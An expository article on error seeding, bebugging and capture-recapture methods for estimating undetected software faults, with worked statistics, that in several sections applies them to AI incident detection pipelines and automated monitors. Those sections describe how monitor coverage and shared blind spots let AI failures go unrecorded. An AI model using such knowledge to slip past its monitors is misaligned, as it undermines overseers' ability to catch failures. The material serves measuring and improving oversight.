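# Error seeding and the estimation of undetected failures

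## What error seeding is and where it came from

Error seeding is a method for estimating how many defects a search has missed. Someone adds known defects to a system that already contains unknown ones, lets the search run, and counts how many of the planted defects it finds. If the search finds most of them, it has probably found most of the real ones too. The method, also called fault seeding or bebugging, entered software testing in the early 1970s.

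The number of defects found in a program does not show how many remain. A tester who has found 219 may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, reports two counterintuitive findings from the 1970s. Trivial faults can escape notice until late in testing. Also, the more faults testers have found in a piece of code, the more likely it is to contain others. A tester who wants to know when to stop therefore needs an estimate of how many defects remain.

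Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives a small worked example. Someone plants 100 faults in a project without telling the testers, who later find 73 of them along with 219 real faults. If the testers have also found 73 per cent of the real faults, there were 300 real faults in total and 81 are still in the code. The 27 planted faults they missed are still there too, so the code has 108 faults until someone removes the planted ones. Cameron repeats a warning from a standard guide to software engineering that planting faults carries the obvious risk of leaving them in the code.

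The estimate depends on the assumption that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted faults were easier to find, and the testers had found only half of the real ones, the test results would be the same but 219 real faults would remain instead of 81.

Mutation testing is closely related to error seeding. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the same tests on every copy. The share of copies that fail at least one test measures how well the tests detect faults. Error seeding also uses its planted faults to estimate how many real faults are left.

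### Faults, failures and AI incidents

A *fault* is a defect in a system, such as a wrong line of code. A *failure* occurs when the system behaves wrongly. In Pfleeger's example, a program should answer a query only for users permitted to see the data, and it fails when it answers anyone else. The fault might be a single missing check. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure because no user supplies the input that triggers it.

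The number of faults in a program can therefore be very different from the number of failures they cause. If one fault is set off by one request in a hundred and another by one request in a million, then over a million requests the first causes about 10,000 failures and the second about one. Removing either fault halves the number of faults, but removing the common one prevents nearly all of the failures, while removing the rare one makes no difference that users will notice. Real software shows this kind of spread. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and estimated how often each error caused a failure. It concludes that the rates varied widely enough to invalidate many of the reliability models then in popular use.

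An *AI incident* is a failure of an AI system in use that caused harm or nearly did. Estimating how many AI incidents went unnoticed means counting occasions when a system failed, whereas the early work on error seeding counts defects. This difference affects what one would plant. One can test a team of debuggers by planting a wrong line of code, but testing a system for catching AI incidents requires staging a failure, such as a conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A *planted case* is a known fault or a staged failure that somebody puts in on purpose to see whether the search finds it. A *real case* is a fault or failure that nobody planted. The older papers call a real fault an indigenous error.

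The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of cases that a search finds. In Cameron's example, it is 0.73 for the planted faults. The *miss rate* is one minus the detection rate, so it is 0.27 for those faults. Nobody can observe either rate directly for the real faults, because their total number is unknown.

### From radar screens to program listings

People planted cases for human watchers before they did so for programmers. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an American Cold War air-defence system that combined radar with computers. An operator might spend eight hours watching a screen for something that almost never appeared, such as an unidentified aircraft. Performance tests showed that operators stayed alert only if artificial events appeared on the screen from time to time, so the system generated some. Because it recorded each one, it could also keep a running estimate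 of how well each operator was doing.

SAGE's engineers also combined simulated inputs with live data for other purposes. R. F. Martina, a senior test director, recalls in *Stories about SAGE* that the team that integrated and certified new sectors programmed a way to do this, apparently to test the installations rather than the operators.

Gerald Weinberg applied the idea to programming in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*. His *Out of Print Books by Gerald M. Weinberg* dates the book to 1971, though some accounts give 1970. Weinberg wanted to counter programmers' overconfidence. A system would insert random errors into a program under test, record their locations and types, and hide this record from the programmer. Weinberg called the practice "bebugging" and valued it chiefly for training, motivation and evaluation. Programmers would look harder because they knew that their program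 contained errors and that somebody else had put them there.

Weinberg's passage already suggests briefly that the rate at which a programmer finds the known errors could be used to estimate the rate at which the same programmer is removing the unknown ones. Weinberg did not go on to calculate how many faults remained, and conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as one can imitate a real aircraft on a radar screen. A simulated aircraft only has to produce the right marks on the display, but a programming mistake usually comes from misunderstanding the problem, which is hard to do on purpose.

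Harlan Mills of IBM proposed using planted errors to estimate the number of real ones. Rudner (1977), in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a technical report for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, credits the idea to Mills and traces it to an internal memorandum. Some sources date Mills's work to 1970, but Pfleeger and the National Bureau of Standards' *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1981) both cite a 1972 IBM report on the statistical validation of computer programs.

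In Mills's scheme, as Pfleeger describes it, one member of a test team plants a known number of faults and the other members find as many faults as they can. If they find 70 of 100 planted faults, about 30 per cent of the real ones probably remain. Mills also used planted faults to check a claim that a program contains no more than some small number of real faults. The tester plants faults and tests until all of them have been found. The fewer real faults the tester finds in the process, the stronger the support for the claim. For both uses, the National Bureau of Standards requires that the planted errors be statistically similar to the real ones and that neither the planting nor the testing favour one group over the other.

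Mills's purpose conflicts slightly with Weinberg's. Weinberg wanted planted errors to make programmers search harder. An estimator would prefer that they had no effect on the search, since the aim is to measure the detection rate of the search as it normally runs.

### The wildlife census

Biologists had used the same arithmetic for many years before either proposal to estimate populations of fish and other animals that they could not count directly. They catch some animals, tag them and let them go. Later they catch a second sample and count the tagged animals in it. If a fifth of the second sample is tagged, then about a fifth of the whole population is too, so the population is about five times the number they tagged.

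Seeding a program corresponds to a variant of this census in which one releases marked fish from elsewhere into the lake instead of catching and tagging fish already there. One then takes a catch, estimates the enlarged population and subtracts the number of fish added. Rudner points out that the two procedures are statistically identical if all the fish are equally easy to catch.

M. Hyman, in a proposal that Rudner also traces to an internal memorandum, suggested that programmers use the tagging census directly, without planting errors. Two people debug the same program independently, and each lists the faults they find. The faults on the first person's list correspond to the tagged animals, and the faults on both lists correspond to the recaptures. *Tagging*, or capture-recapture, means estimating a total from the overlap between two independent searches.

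Pfleeger works through a case with two test groups. Group 1 finds 25 faults, Group 2 finds 30, and 15 of these faults are found by both. Group 1 has found half of the faults that Group 2 found. If Group 1 is equally good at finding faults throughout the program, its 25 faults are about half of the total, so the program held about 50. Together the groups have found 40 different faults, so about ten remain.

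Seeding requires someone to decide what typical faults look like before the search has found the real ones. Pfleeger suggests that records from similar past projects help, but only if the organisation has done such projects, and projects that seem similar can differ in unexpected ways. Tagging avoids this problem because both searchers look for real faults. But it requires a second search, and if both searchers find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, their lists will agree closely and the estimate will be too low.

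Programs also differ from lakes in that a programmer who corrects one error may introduce another, and two debuggers who correct the same error differently will end up with different programs, each with its own number of errors. Rudner acknowledged these difficulties but set them aside, starting from "the rash assumption that basically the process works" to find out how accurate the estimates would be if it did. An experiment was still needed to answer the practical questions.

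### Three assumptions

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, reported an experiment of this kind. A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, identifies three assumptions on which the method depends:

- Planted and real faults are about equally easy to find.
- All faults are equally easy to find, at least within each type.
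- Faults do not affect one another. The presence or removal of one fault neither hides another nor exposes it.

The simplest estimates need the assumptions about difficulty to hold in a strict form called *equal catchability*, in which every case, planted or real, has the same chance of discovery. Rudner doubted that this was true of programs. There was little hard data in 1977, but the general impression was that any debugger would find some errors quickly while others were consistently hard to find. The third assumption can fail in ordinary ways. For example, a fault that stops a program halfway through a calculation, whether planted or real, will hide every fault in the second half.

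### The same question about AI failures

This reasoning applies to any search for a hidden population, not just to programs or fish, provided there is either a way to add known members or a second, independent search. Organisations that operate AI systems also search for a hidden population, the occasions when those systems went wrong. Their search is a *detection pipeline*, the steps that lead from an AI failure to its entry in a record: logging, automated flagging, filtering, human review, escalation, and disclosure. A *monitor* does the automated flagging. It is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads records of an AI system's activity and flags suspicious ones.

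A failure can drop out at any step, and small losses add up. If each of the six steps passed on 90% of the failures that reached it, only about 53% of the failures that entered the pipeline would be recorded. Other failures never enter the pipeline, because it may monitor only part of what the AI system does. The share it monitors is its *coverage*.

A record of AI incidents, like the testers' list of 219 faults, holds only the cases that somebody found. An operator could stage 100 failures, send them through the pipeline and count how many are recorded as incidents. If 73 are, the operator might conclude that the pipeline misses about 27 per cent of real AI failures. Whether that conclusion is justified depends a good deal on whether a staged failure is more like SAGE's simulated aircraft or Weinberg's imitation bug.

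## The estimators and their margins of error

If all faults are equally catchable, the faults that a search finds are a random sample of all the faults in the program, so planted faults should make up about the same share of both. Because the number of planted faults is known, simple proportion then gives an estimate of the total.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* writes N for the total number of faults in the program, including the planted ones, t for the number planted, s for the number of faults the search finds, and c for the number of planted faults among those finds. Equal shares mean that c/s is about t/N, which rearranges to

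N ≈ st/c

In Rudner's example the program contains 20 planted faults, and a debugger finds 25 faults, 6 of them planted. The estimate is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83 faults in all. Subtracting the 20 planted faults leaves 63 real ones. The debugger has found 19 of those, so about 44 remain.

The program in the example holds 100 faults, 80 of them real. The debugger would have had to find 5 planted faults instead of 6 to get the right answer. Finding 4 would have given an estimate of 125 faults, 105 of them real. Finding one planted fault more than 5 therefore lowers the estimate by 17, and finding one fewer raises it by 25. No value in between is possible, because the number of planted faults found must be a whole number. Rudner calls this integer error. It matters much less with large counts. If a program held 10,000 faults, 1,000 of them planted, and the search found 1,000, then finding 99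 planted faults instead of 100 would change the estimate by only 1 per cent.

### How likely each result is

The probability of each result comes from a standard model of drawing balls from an urn. The urn holds N balls, of which t are red (the planted faults) and the rest white (the real ones). Someone draws s balls blindfold without putting any back. The probability of drawing exactly c red balls is

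P(c) = C(t, c) × C(N − t, s − c) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The first factor counts the ways to choose the planted faults that the search finds, the second counts the ways to choose the real ones, and the denominator counts every possible set of s finds. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. The average value of c is st/N, which is 5 in Rudner's example.

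If a program has 100 faults, 20 of them planted, and a search finds 25, the formula gives a 23 per cent chance that exactly 5 of those found are planted, a 20 per cent chance of 4 and a 19 per cent chance of 6. In the remaining 39 per cent of searches, the debugger finds either 3 or fewer planted faults, which makes the estimate 167 or more, or at least 7, which makes it 71 or less. So even when every assumption holds, about two estimates in five miss the true total of 100 by more than a quarter.

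In practice the tester knows c and wants N. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the value of N that makes the observed result most probable. To find it, one compares the probability of the result for a program with N faults with the probability for a program with N − 1. The ratio of the two is

(N − s)(N − t) / [N(N − s − t + c)]

Multiplying out shows that this ratio exceeds one exactly when Nc is less than st. The probability therefore rises until N reaches st/c and falls afterwards, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is the simple proportion's estimate, st/c, rounded down to a whole number.

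An estimate of 83 faults does not fit much better than nearby values. A debugger who makes 25 finds has a 22 per cent chance of finding exactly 6 planted faults if the program holds 83 faults, and a 19 per cent chance if it holds 100, so one search of this size gives little basis for choosing between the two totals.

### Correcting the bias

The ratio estimate is also too high on average. One planted fault too few raises it by more than one too many lowers it, so the errors do not cancel. Weighting every possible result in Rudner's example by its probability gives an average estimate of about 119 for a program with 100 faults. (The ratio has no value when the search finds no planted faults. For that case Rudner sets c to one half.)

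A small change removes nearly all of this bias:

N ≈ (s + 1)(t + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

With 6 planted faults found, this gives an estimated total of 26 × 21 / 7 − 1 = 77 faults, of which 57 are real. With 5 found, the estimated total is 90, and with 4 it is about 108. The average estimate over every possible result is 99.9.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one test. Here the corrected figure of 57 real faults is further from the true 80 than the uncorrected 63. Rudner also considers a program with 270 faults, 60 of them planted, in which the search finds 60 faults. The plain ratio averages 284 and the corrected estimate 270, but the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls only from about 67 to 60. Rudner recommends the corrected version for programs with more than about 50 faults. Below that number, the plain ratio has the smaller typical error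 despite its bias.

The correction also stops working when the search is likely to find no planted faults. If a program has 20 faults, 5 of them planted, and the search finds 4 of the 20, the corrected estimate of the total averages only 16.9.

### Detection rate and number of real faults

The same test yields two estimates. One is the detection rate, c/t, which is 6/20 or 30 per cent in Rudner's example. The other is the total number of real faults, which equals the number of real faults found divided by the detection rate. In the example, this is 19 / 0.30, or about 63. This matches the earlier answer because st/c − t equals (s − c) divided by c/t.

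The detection rate can be estimated from the planted cases alone. In a description of seeding models from the National Academies Press, the assessment of a test depends on the percentage of planted faults still undiscovered when it ends. A company that stages failures to check its detection pipeline could estimate the pipeline's detection rate before any real AI incident occurs.

Estimating the number of real faults from the detection rate requires that the search find real faults at the same rate as planted ones, and that the tester count the real finds accurately. At a detection rate of 30 per cent, each find counted as real adds 3.3 faults to the estimate, so any error in the count is multiplied by 3.3. If 4 of the 19 finds counted as real turned out to be false reports, the estimate would fall from 63 to 50.

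The method is weakest when the search finds no real faults. The estimate is then zero divided by 0.30, which is zero, even though the search misses 70 per cent of faults. A program with five real faults would produce this result about 17 per cent of the time. The chance of finding none drops below 5 per cent only when the program has nine or more real faults, so the result is compatible with as many as eight.

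### The same algebra for tagging

In tagging, t is the number of faults the first debugger finds, s the number the second finds, and c the number both find. The formulas are unchanged, but N now counts only real faults, so there are no planted faults to subtract. With the figures from Rudner's example, tagging gives an estimate of 83 real faults. The two debuggers have found 39 different faults between them (20 + 25 − 6), so about 44 remain. Seeding gives the same estimate of remaining real faults, but it also leaves the 14 planted faults that nobody found in the program.

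The practical differences are mostly about cost. In *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a report for the US Naval Surface Weapons Center, Farr (1983) doubts that many organisations can afford two teams to test the same program. When a schedule slips, managers usually make up the time by cutting testing. Rudner is more optimistic because, if the programmers must find and fix all the faults anyway, the only wasted effort in tagging is the second discovery of faults that both debuggers find. In seeding, creating the planted faults and finding them are both extra work.

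Tagging also extends easily to more people, since three debuggers form three pairs and each pair provides an estimate. In the program with 270 faults, averaging three corrected estimates reduces the typical error from 60 to about 35. This figure slightly overstates the benefit, because the pairs share members and are not fully independent.

Tagging depends on how two people search. If their techniques differ, so that each tends to find faults the other would miss, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With seeding, the tester decides how many faults to plant and where to put them, and only one search is subject to chance.

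Farr also describes a variant by Basin that samples lines of code instead of faults. Someone puts errors into n randomly chosen statements of a program with M statements. A tester then examines r random statements and finds real errors in k₁ of them and planted errors in k₂. The estimated number of real errors is the whole-number part of k₁(M − n + 1)/(r − k₂). If a program has 10,000 statements, 100 of them with planted errors, and a tester examines 500 and finds 10 real and 5 planted errors, the estimate is 200 real errors. Random selection gives every error the same chance of inclusion, so the estimate doesn't depend on which errors a test happens to trigger. But the tester must recognise every error in the statements they examine.

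### Margins of error

If a search finds 6 of 20 faults, the estimated chance that it finds a fault of that kind is 30 per cent, but 20 faults are too few to estimate that chance precisely. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. There is about a 2.5 per cent probability of finding 6 or more of the 20 if the true chance is 12 per cent, and the same probability of finding 6 or fewer if it is 54 per cent.

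Dividing the 19 real faults found by these two rates gives a range of about 35 to 160 real faults around the estimate of 63. The range is lopsided because the detection rate is in the denominator, so a low rate raises the estimated total much more than a high rate reduces it.

This interval assumes that the search finds each planted fault independently of the others. If one untried test would have exposed five of the planted faults together, the 20 faults provide less information than 20 independent ones would, and the interval should be wider. Estimating a rate near 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points would require about 80 independent planted faults.

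Even the range of 35 to 160 is too narrow, because it treats the 19 real finds as fixed. With different luck, the same search might have found 15 or 23. The hypergeometric formula allows for chance in both groups. The resulting range includes every total N for which a result as extreme as the one observed has more than a 2.5 per cent chance in either direction. In Rudner's example, N runs from 51 to 198, which means between 31 and 178 real faults.

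Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits and maximum-likelihood estimates for Mills's method under two ways of testing. In fixed-size testing, the testers decide beforehand how many faults to find in total, and the number of planted faults among them is left to chance. In sequential testing, they continue until they meet some condition, such as finding a certain number of planted faults.

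The choice of stopping rule leaves the best estimate unchanged but affects the limits. Suppose the debugger in Rudner's example had decided to stop at the sixth planted fault and reached it on the 25th find. The probability of this result is the hypergeometric probability multiplied by 6/25, the chance that the last of the 25 finds is a planted one. This factor does not involve N, so the estimate is still 83. The limits, however, depend on the other results that could have occurred, and these differ under the new rule. The upper limit stays at 178 real faults, but the lower limit moves from 31 to 34. A tester should therefore record the stopping rule along with the faults found.

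Rudner calculated approximate limits for tagging by replacing the hypergeometric distribution with a normal curve. When two debuggers find 25 faults each and have 4 in common, the ratio estimate is 156 and the 90 per cent interval runs from 88 to 328. With 7 in common, the estimate is 89 and the interval runs from 62 to 148. Three more shared faults lower the estimate by 67, but the two intervals overlap.

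Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) noted in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* that most work on tagging estimates for inspections, in which several people look for faults in the same document, gave only single estimates without such intervals. They investigated the intervals. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* lists extreme over- and underestimates as a known weakness of the method. Overestimates waste effort on searching for nonexistent faults, and underestimates let real faults through.

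### When the search finds every planted case

A search that finds all the planted cases has an observed detection rate of 100 per cent, but its true rate may be lower. If each case has a chance p of discovery, the chance of finding all n of them is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent lower bound on the detection rate. With four planted cases the bound is 47 per cent, because a search with that detection rate would find all four about one time in twenty.

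| Planted cases, all found | 95% lower bound on the detection rate | Real faults that may remain for every 100 found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 111 |
| 10 | 74% | 35 |
| 30 | 90% | 11 |
| 59 | 95% | 5 |
| 299 | 99% | 1 |

The last column is the miss rate at the bound divided by the detection rate. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and it leaves out the further chance variation in the number of real faults found.

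When a search finds all n planted cases, and n is more than about ten, the largest plausible miss rate is close to 3/n. Halving that rate takes twice as many planted cases, again all found. The same arithmetic applies when a detection pipeline catches every staged AI failure. Small tests of this kind can rule out only very poor detection rates.

If a search finds 58 of 59 planted cases instead of all 59, the single miss lowers the lower bound from 95 to about 92 per cent.

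### Mills's test of a claim

A customer may care less about the exact number of faults than about whether it is below some limit. The hypergeometric distribution can test such a claim. Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives an example with 100 planted faults and a claim that the program contains 50 real ones. If the claim is true, about 10 of the first 15 faults found should be planted. The probability that 5 or fewer are planted is about 1 per cent, so a result of only 5 would make the claim doubtful.

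The calculation was laborious by hand in 1974, and the usual approximations are poor when the search has found most of the faults. Mills's own check, called Assert, Insert and Test, is simpler: the tester continues until all S planted faults (the number called t above) have come to light. If more than K real faults turn up along the way, a claim of at most K is false. If not, the claim stands with a confidence of

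S/(S + K + 1)

The formula follows from the order in which the faults appear. Suppose the claim is only just false, so the program contains K + 1 real faults. There are then S + K + 1 faults in total, and if all are equally catchable, each is equally likely to be found last. The test fails to reject the claim only if a real fault is still hidden when the tester finds the last planted one, which means that the last fault in the order is real. The probability of that is (K + 1)/(S + K + 1), so the test rejects the false claim with probability S/(S + K + 1). This probability is higher if the program has more than K + 1 real faults.

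Ten planted faults give a confidence of 10/11, or 91 per cent, in the claim that a program has no real faults. A contract that required 98 per cent confidence would need 49 planted faults. Weaker claims need more planted faults for the same confidence, and 10 give only 67 per cent for the claim that there are at most four real faults. Pfleeger writes the denominator with a minus sign in front of K, the claimed maximum number of real faults. This makes no difference when K is zero, but with 10 planted faults and a claim of at most four real ones, it would give an impossible confidence of 143 per cent.

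Pfleeger also mistakenly explains the confidence as the probability that the program has no faults. A confidence of 91 per cent means that if the program had one real fault, the test would have found it 91 per cent of the time. The probability that the program has no faults also depends on how common faults were before the test. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 similar programs contain one real fault and the other 100 contain none. The test would miss the fault in about 82 of the 900 and would pass all 100 programs with no faults. Only 55 per cent of the programs that passed would have no faults.

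Mills suggested charting the estimate as the test goes on. In Richards's example, the tester plants eight faults and claims that there are at most four real ones. When the tester has found four planted faults and three real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 8 × 3 / 4 = 6, which is above the claimed maximum. The next four faults found are all planted, so the test ends with three real faults found, an estimate of three and a confidence of 8/13, or 62 per cent.

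Finding the last planted fault can take a long time, so Richards also gives a version that stops after the tester has found j of the S planted faults. Its confidence is C(S, j − 1)/C(S + K + 1, K + j). For the claim that there are no real faults, this simplifies to j/(S + 1). A tester who stops after finding 9 of 10 planted faults and no real ones can report 82 per cent confidence, compared with 91 per cent after finding all 10.

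The table of lower bounds applies only to searches whose length was fixed in advance, so it does not apply to Mills's procedure. Under that procedure the tester continues until every planted fault has turned up, so even a poor search always ends with a perfect score.

Mills's formula depends heavily on equal catchability because it assumes that every fault is equally likely to be found last. Suppose a program has one real fault and ten planted ones. If all are equally easy to find, the test has a 91 per cent chance of exposing a false claim that there are no real faults. That chance falls to 73 per cent if, at any moment, the tester is twice as likely to find a given planted fault as the real one, and to 25 per cent if the tester is ten times as likely. In all three cases, a tester who found the ten planted faults and no real ones would report 91 per cent.

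### How many faults to plant

Rudner starts from a rough guess at the total number of faults and a target for the typical error. If a program has about 150 faults, including the planted ones, and the tester will accept a typical error of 30, then the number planted multiplied by the number found should be about 2,000. The tester could plant 45 faults and search until 45 faults, planted or real, have been found. Planting 20 and searching until 100 have been found would give a slightly smaller error but take much longer. Subtracting the planted faults from the estimated total does not reduce the error, so with 45 planted, the estimate of about 105 real faults still has a typical error of 30.

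Under this plan, the search should find about 13 of the planted faults. Farr cites a stricter recommendation from Schick and Wolverton that the expected number exceed 20, to keep the bias of the plain ratio small. In Rudner's first example, the expected number was 5.

Small programs need proportionally more work. To reach the same expected overlap of 13, a tester could plant 200 faults and find 200 in a program with 3,000, which is a fifteenth of the total. In a program with 30 faults, the tester would have to plant 20 and find 20, which is two-thirds of the total.

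Planting faults is not always worth the trouble. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared three ways to run a test. In a *removal* design, programmers correct each fault when it first causes a failure and record only the time, so they must estimate the total number of faults from how quickly failures become rarer. In a *recapture* design, they also correct the fault but leave a counter in its place to record each later time it would have caused a failure. In a *seeding* design, they plant faults first and then use either of the other two methods.

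A tester using removal alone has difficulty distinguishing a program with few faults from a test that finds faults slowly, since both produce few failures. If failures do not become rarer during the test, the best-fitting number of faults is infinite. Planting a known number of faults solves this problem because the tester can then estimate separately how fast the test finds faults. The benefit is greatest in short tests. The table gives the standard error that Lloyd and colleagues calculated for the removal design in a program with 400 real faults.

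| Faults planted | Search finds 18% | Search finds 33% | Search finds 63% | Search finds 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 737 | 248 | 54 | 19 |
| 40 | 139 | 89 | 38 | 16 |
| 200 | 73 | 49 | 25 | 13 |
| 400 | 60 | 40 | 21 | 11 |

When the search finds 18 per cent of the faults, planting 40 faults reduces the standard error from 737 to 139. Increasing the number planted from 200 to 400 reduces it only from 73 to 60. At this level of effort, the removal method without planted faults failed to produce a finite estimate in 54 per cent of 500 simulated tests. With 40 planted faults it failed in 32 per cent, and Lloyd and colleagues report no failures with 200. When the search finds 83 per cent of the faults, planting makes much less difference.

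The counters in the recapture design provide some of the same information. With no planted faults, the design's standard error at the lowest level of effort is 137, almost the same as for removal with 40 planted. With 200 planted, the two designs differ little at that level, with standard errors of 67 for recapture and 73 for removal.

These comparisons leave out the extra work of finding planted faults. When Lloyd and colleagues assumed that every discovery took the same effort, whether the fault was real, planted or already known, planting still brought large gains in short tests. Removal and recapture were about equally efficient once the tester had planted half as many faults as there were real ones. In tests thorough enough to find about two thirds of the faults, planting brought no gain, and plain removal was better than recapture. The advice would change if some discoveries took more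 effort than others, for instance if a tester could recognise a planted fault at once but needed a day to diagnose a real one.

The right number to plant thus depends on the number of real faults, which is what the tester is trying to find out. For software that goes through repeated rounds of testing, Lloyd and colleagues suggest taking the previous round's estimate and subtracting the faults programmers have corrected since. They assume that all faults are equally likely to be found, so their standard errors cover only random error. Planting more faults reduces random error, but it cannot correct an estimate that is wrong because the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones.

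## When some faults are harder to find than others

Suppose a program contains 100 real faults, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard to find. A search has a 0.9 chance of finding each easy fault and a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one. On average it finds 45 easy faults and 5 hard ones, and the tester must estimate from these 50 how many the search missed.

If the tester planted only easy faults, the search finds 90 per cent of them. From the 50 real faults found, the tester then estimates a total of 50 / 0.9, or about 56, and concludes that six remain when 50 actually do. If half the planted faults are easy and half are hard, the search finds 50 per cent of them, which gives the correct estimate of 100.

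| Share of planted faults that are easy | Detection rate for planted faults | Estimated real faults (true number: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 56 |
| 80% | 74% | 68 |
| 60% | 58% | 86 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 40% | 42% | 119 |
| 0% | 10% | 500 |

For a search of a given length, the planted faults only have to match the real ones in their average chance of being found. Planted faults of medium difficulty, each with a chance of 0.5, would also give an estimate of 100 after one search. If the tester runs a second, equally good search, the two together find 99 per cent of the easy real faults and 19 per cent of the hard ones, 59 in all. They also find 75 per cent of the medium planted faults, so the estimate falls to 79. With the right mix of easy and hard planted faults, the estimate stays at 100 however long the search runs.

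Tagging gives a different answer. Two people who search independently with these chances find 50 faults each. On average they share 40.5 easy faults and 0.5 hard ones, or 41 in all, so they estimate a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they have found 59 different faults, so they would conclude that about two remain, when in fact 41 do, nearly all of them hard.

More generally, if each fault is equally difficult for both searchers, the tagging estimate is close to

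N / (1 + V²)

where N is the true total and V is the standard deviation of the detection chances divided by their mean. In the example the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.4, so V is 0.8 and the estimate is 100 / 1.64, or 61. V is zero only if every fault has the same chance, so any difference in difficulty that both searchers share lowers the estimate.

Seeding can therefore handle faults of unequal difficulty if the tester plants the right mix of easy and hard ones, but tagging cannot if the searchers tend to miss the same faults. Comparing employees' reports of AI failures with an AI monitor's flags would also underestimate the total number of failures if both tend to catch the obvious ones.

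### What raises the estimate and what lowers it

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* lists several reasons why some faults might be harder to find than others: the type of instruction, the test data, the debugger's technique, and the fault's location, for instance inside a loop or behind another fault. Rudner points out that these do not all shift the estimate in the same direction. When the difficulty lies in the fault itself, the second debugger can in practice find only the easier faults, so the method estimates only the number of easier faults.

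Differences in technique have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. Suppose one debugger finds each of the first 50 faults with a chance of 0.9 and each of the other 50 with a chance of 0.1, and the second debugger's chances are reversed. Each still finds 50 faults, but they have only about 9 in common, so the estimate is 2,500 / 9, or 278, instead of 100. Rudner compares such debuggers to people fishing in different waters.

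A real pair of debuggers will usually show both effects, and the size of the overlap alone is not enough to tell which is larger. Rudner did not know whether any one cause dominated, or whether treating all faults as equally easy to find would work well enough in practice.

### Sorting faults by difficulty

One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each level of difficulty. In Rudner's Model 2, a tester can tell by looking at a fault how hard it was to find, and all faults at the same level are equally likely to be found. The tester applies the usual formula to each level and adds the results.

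In the two-class example, a tester might plant 20 easy faults and 20 hard ones. The search finds about 18 of the planted easy faults and 2 of the planted hard ones, along with 45 easy real faults and 5 hard ones. The tester then estimates 45 / 0.9 = 50 easy real faults and 5 / 0.1 = 50 hard ones, which gives the correct total of 100. The planted mix no longer has to match the real one, because the tester estimates each class separately.

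The estimate for the hard class is unreliable, however. The search has a 27 per cent chance of finding only one of the 20 planted hard faults, which would double the estimate for that class to 100. It has a 12 per cent chance of finding none, which would leave no estimate at all. Tagging is even less reliable for this class, because about 60 per cent of the time the two searchers would have no hard fault in common.

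Rudner's example has 2,000 faults, of which 1,200 are easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. The first debugger finds 400 easy faults, 60 medium and 40 hard. The second finds 480 easy faults, 100 medium and none of the hard ones. If the two debuggers have 160 easy and 10 medium faults in common, the separate estimates for those two classes are exactly right, but the hard class has no estimate. Ignoring the classes would give an estimated total of about 1,706.

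Rudner suggests that one debugger continue alone and count the hard faults. Once these appear often enough, two debuggers can repeat the test for that class, and the tester adds the earlier count to the new estimate. This may take a lot of testing, since each class needs enough faults for a reliable estimate.

Model 3 avoids the extra testing by assuming that the tester already knows what share of the program's faults belongs to each class. If 60 per cent are easy, an estimate of 1,200 easy faults implies a total of 2,000. Each class with an estimate gives a separate total. If the debuggers had found 150 easy and 12 medium faults in common instead, the two totals would have been 2,133 and 1,667, which average 1,900.

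A tester who knows what shares of the faults are easy, medium and hard to find can also plant faults in the same proportions. In Rudner's example, 100 planted faults (60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard) bring the total to 2,000. Planted faults then make up 5 per cent of every class, so they should make up about 5 per cent of the faults found, whichever classes the search reaches. The search finds 580 faults, including 29 planted ones but no hard ones. The ordinary formula still gives the correct total, 580 × 100 / 29 = 2,000.

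The 200 hard faults in this total come entirely from the assumption about the mix. If the program had 600 hard faults, the search could produce the same result, and the estimate would still be 2,000 when the true total was 2,400. A tester might take the shares from records of earlier projects, but those records contain only faults that somebody eventually found.

The estimate is also too low when the program has a class of faults that nobody thought of. Suppose the program in the two-class example also has 30 faults that the tests can never trigger. A tester will still estimate 100 faults, whether by planting easy and hard faults in equal numbers or by estimating the two classes separately, but the program has 130.

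### Models with varying detection chances

Statisticians who study animal populations have developed models that allow for unequal chances without requiring anyone to sort the animals into classes. Software researchers applied these models to inspections of documents. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compare four of them:

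- Every inspector has the same chance of finding every fault.
- Some inspectors are better than others, but each is equally good at finding every fault.
- Some faults are harder than others, but all inspectors are equally good.
- Both inspectors and faults vary. The chance that an inspector finds a fault is the inspector's ability multiplied by the ease of finding that fault.

The simple tagging ratio comes from the second model. It still works when one inspector is weak, because someone who finds a random tenth of all faults will also find about a tenth of those on the other inspector's list. Even the fourth model does not cover inspectors who specialise, because it assumes that a better inspector is better at finding every kind of fault.

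For the third model, Briand and colleagues tested an estimator called the *jackknife*, which Burnham and Overton had developed for animal populations. It measures how much the list of faults would shrink if one inspector had not taken part. The faults that would drop off are those that only this inspector found. If many would, another inspector would probably add many new ones. In its simplest version, the estimate is

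N ≈ D + f₁(k − 1)/k

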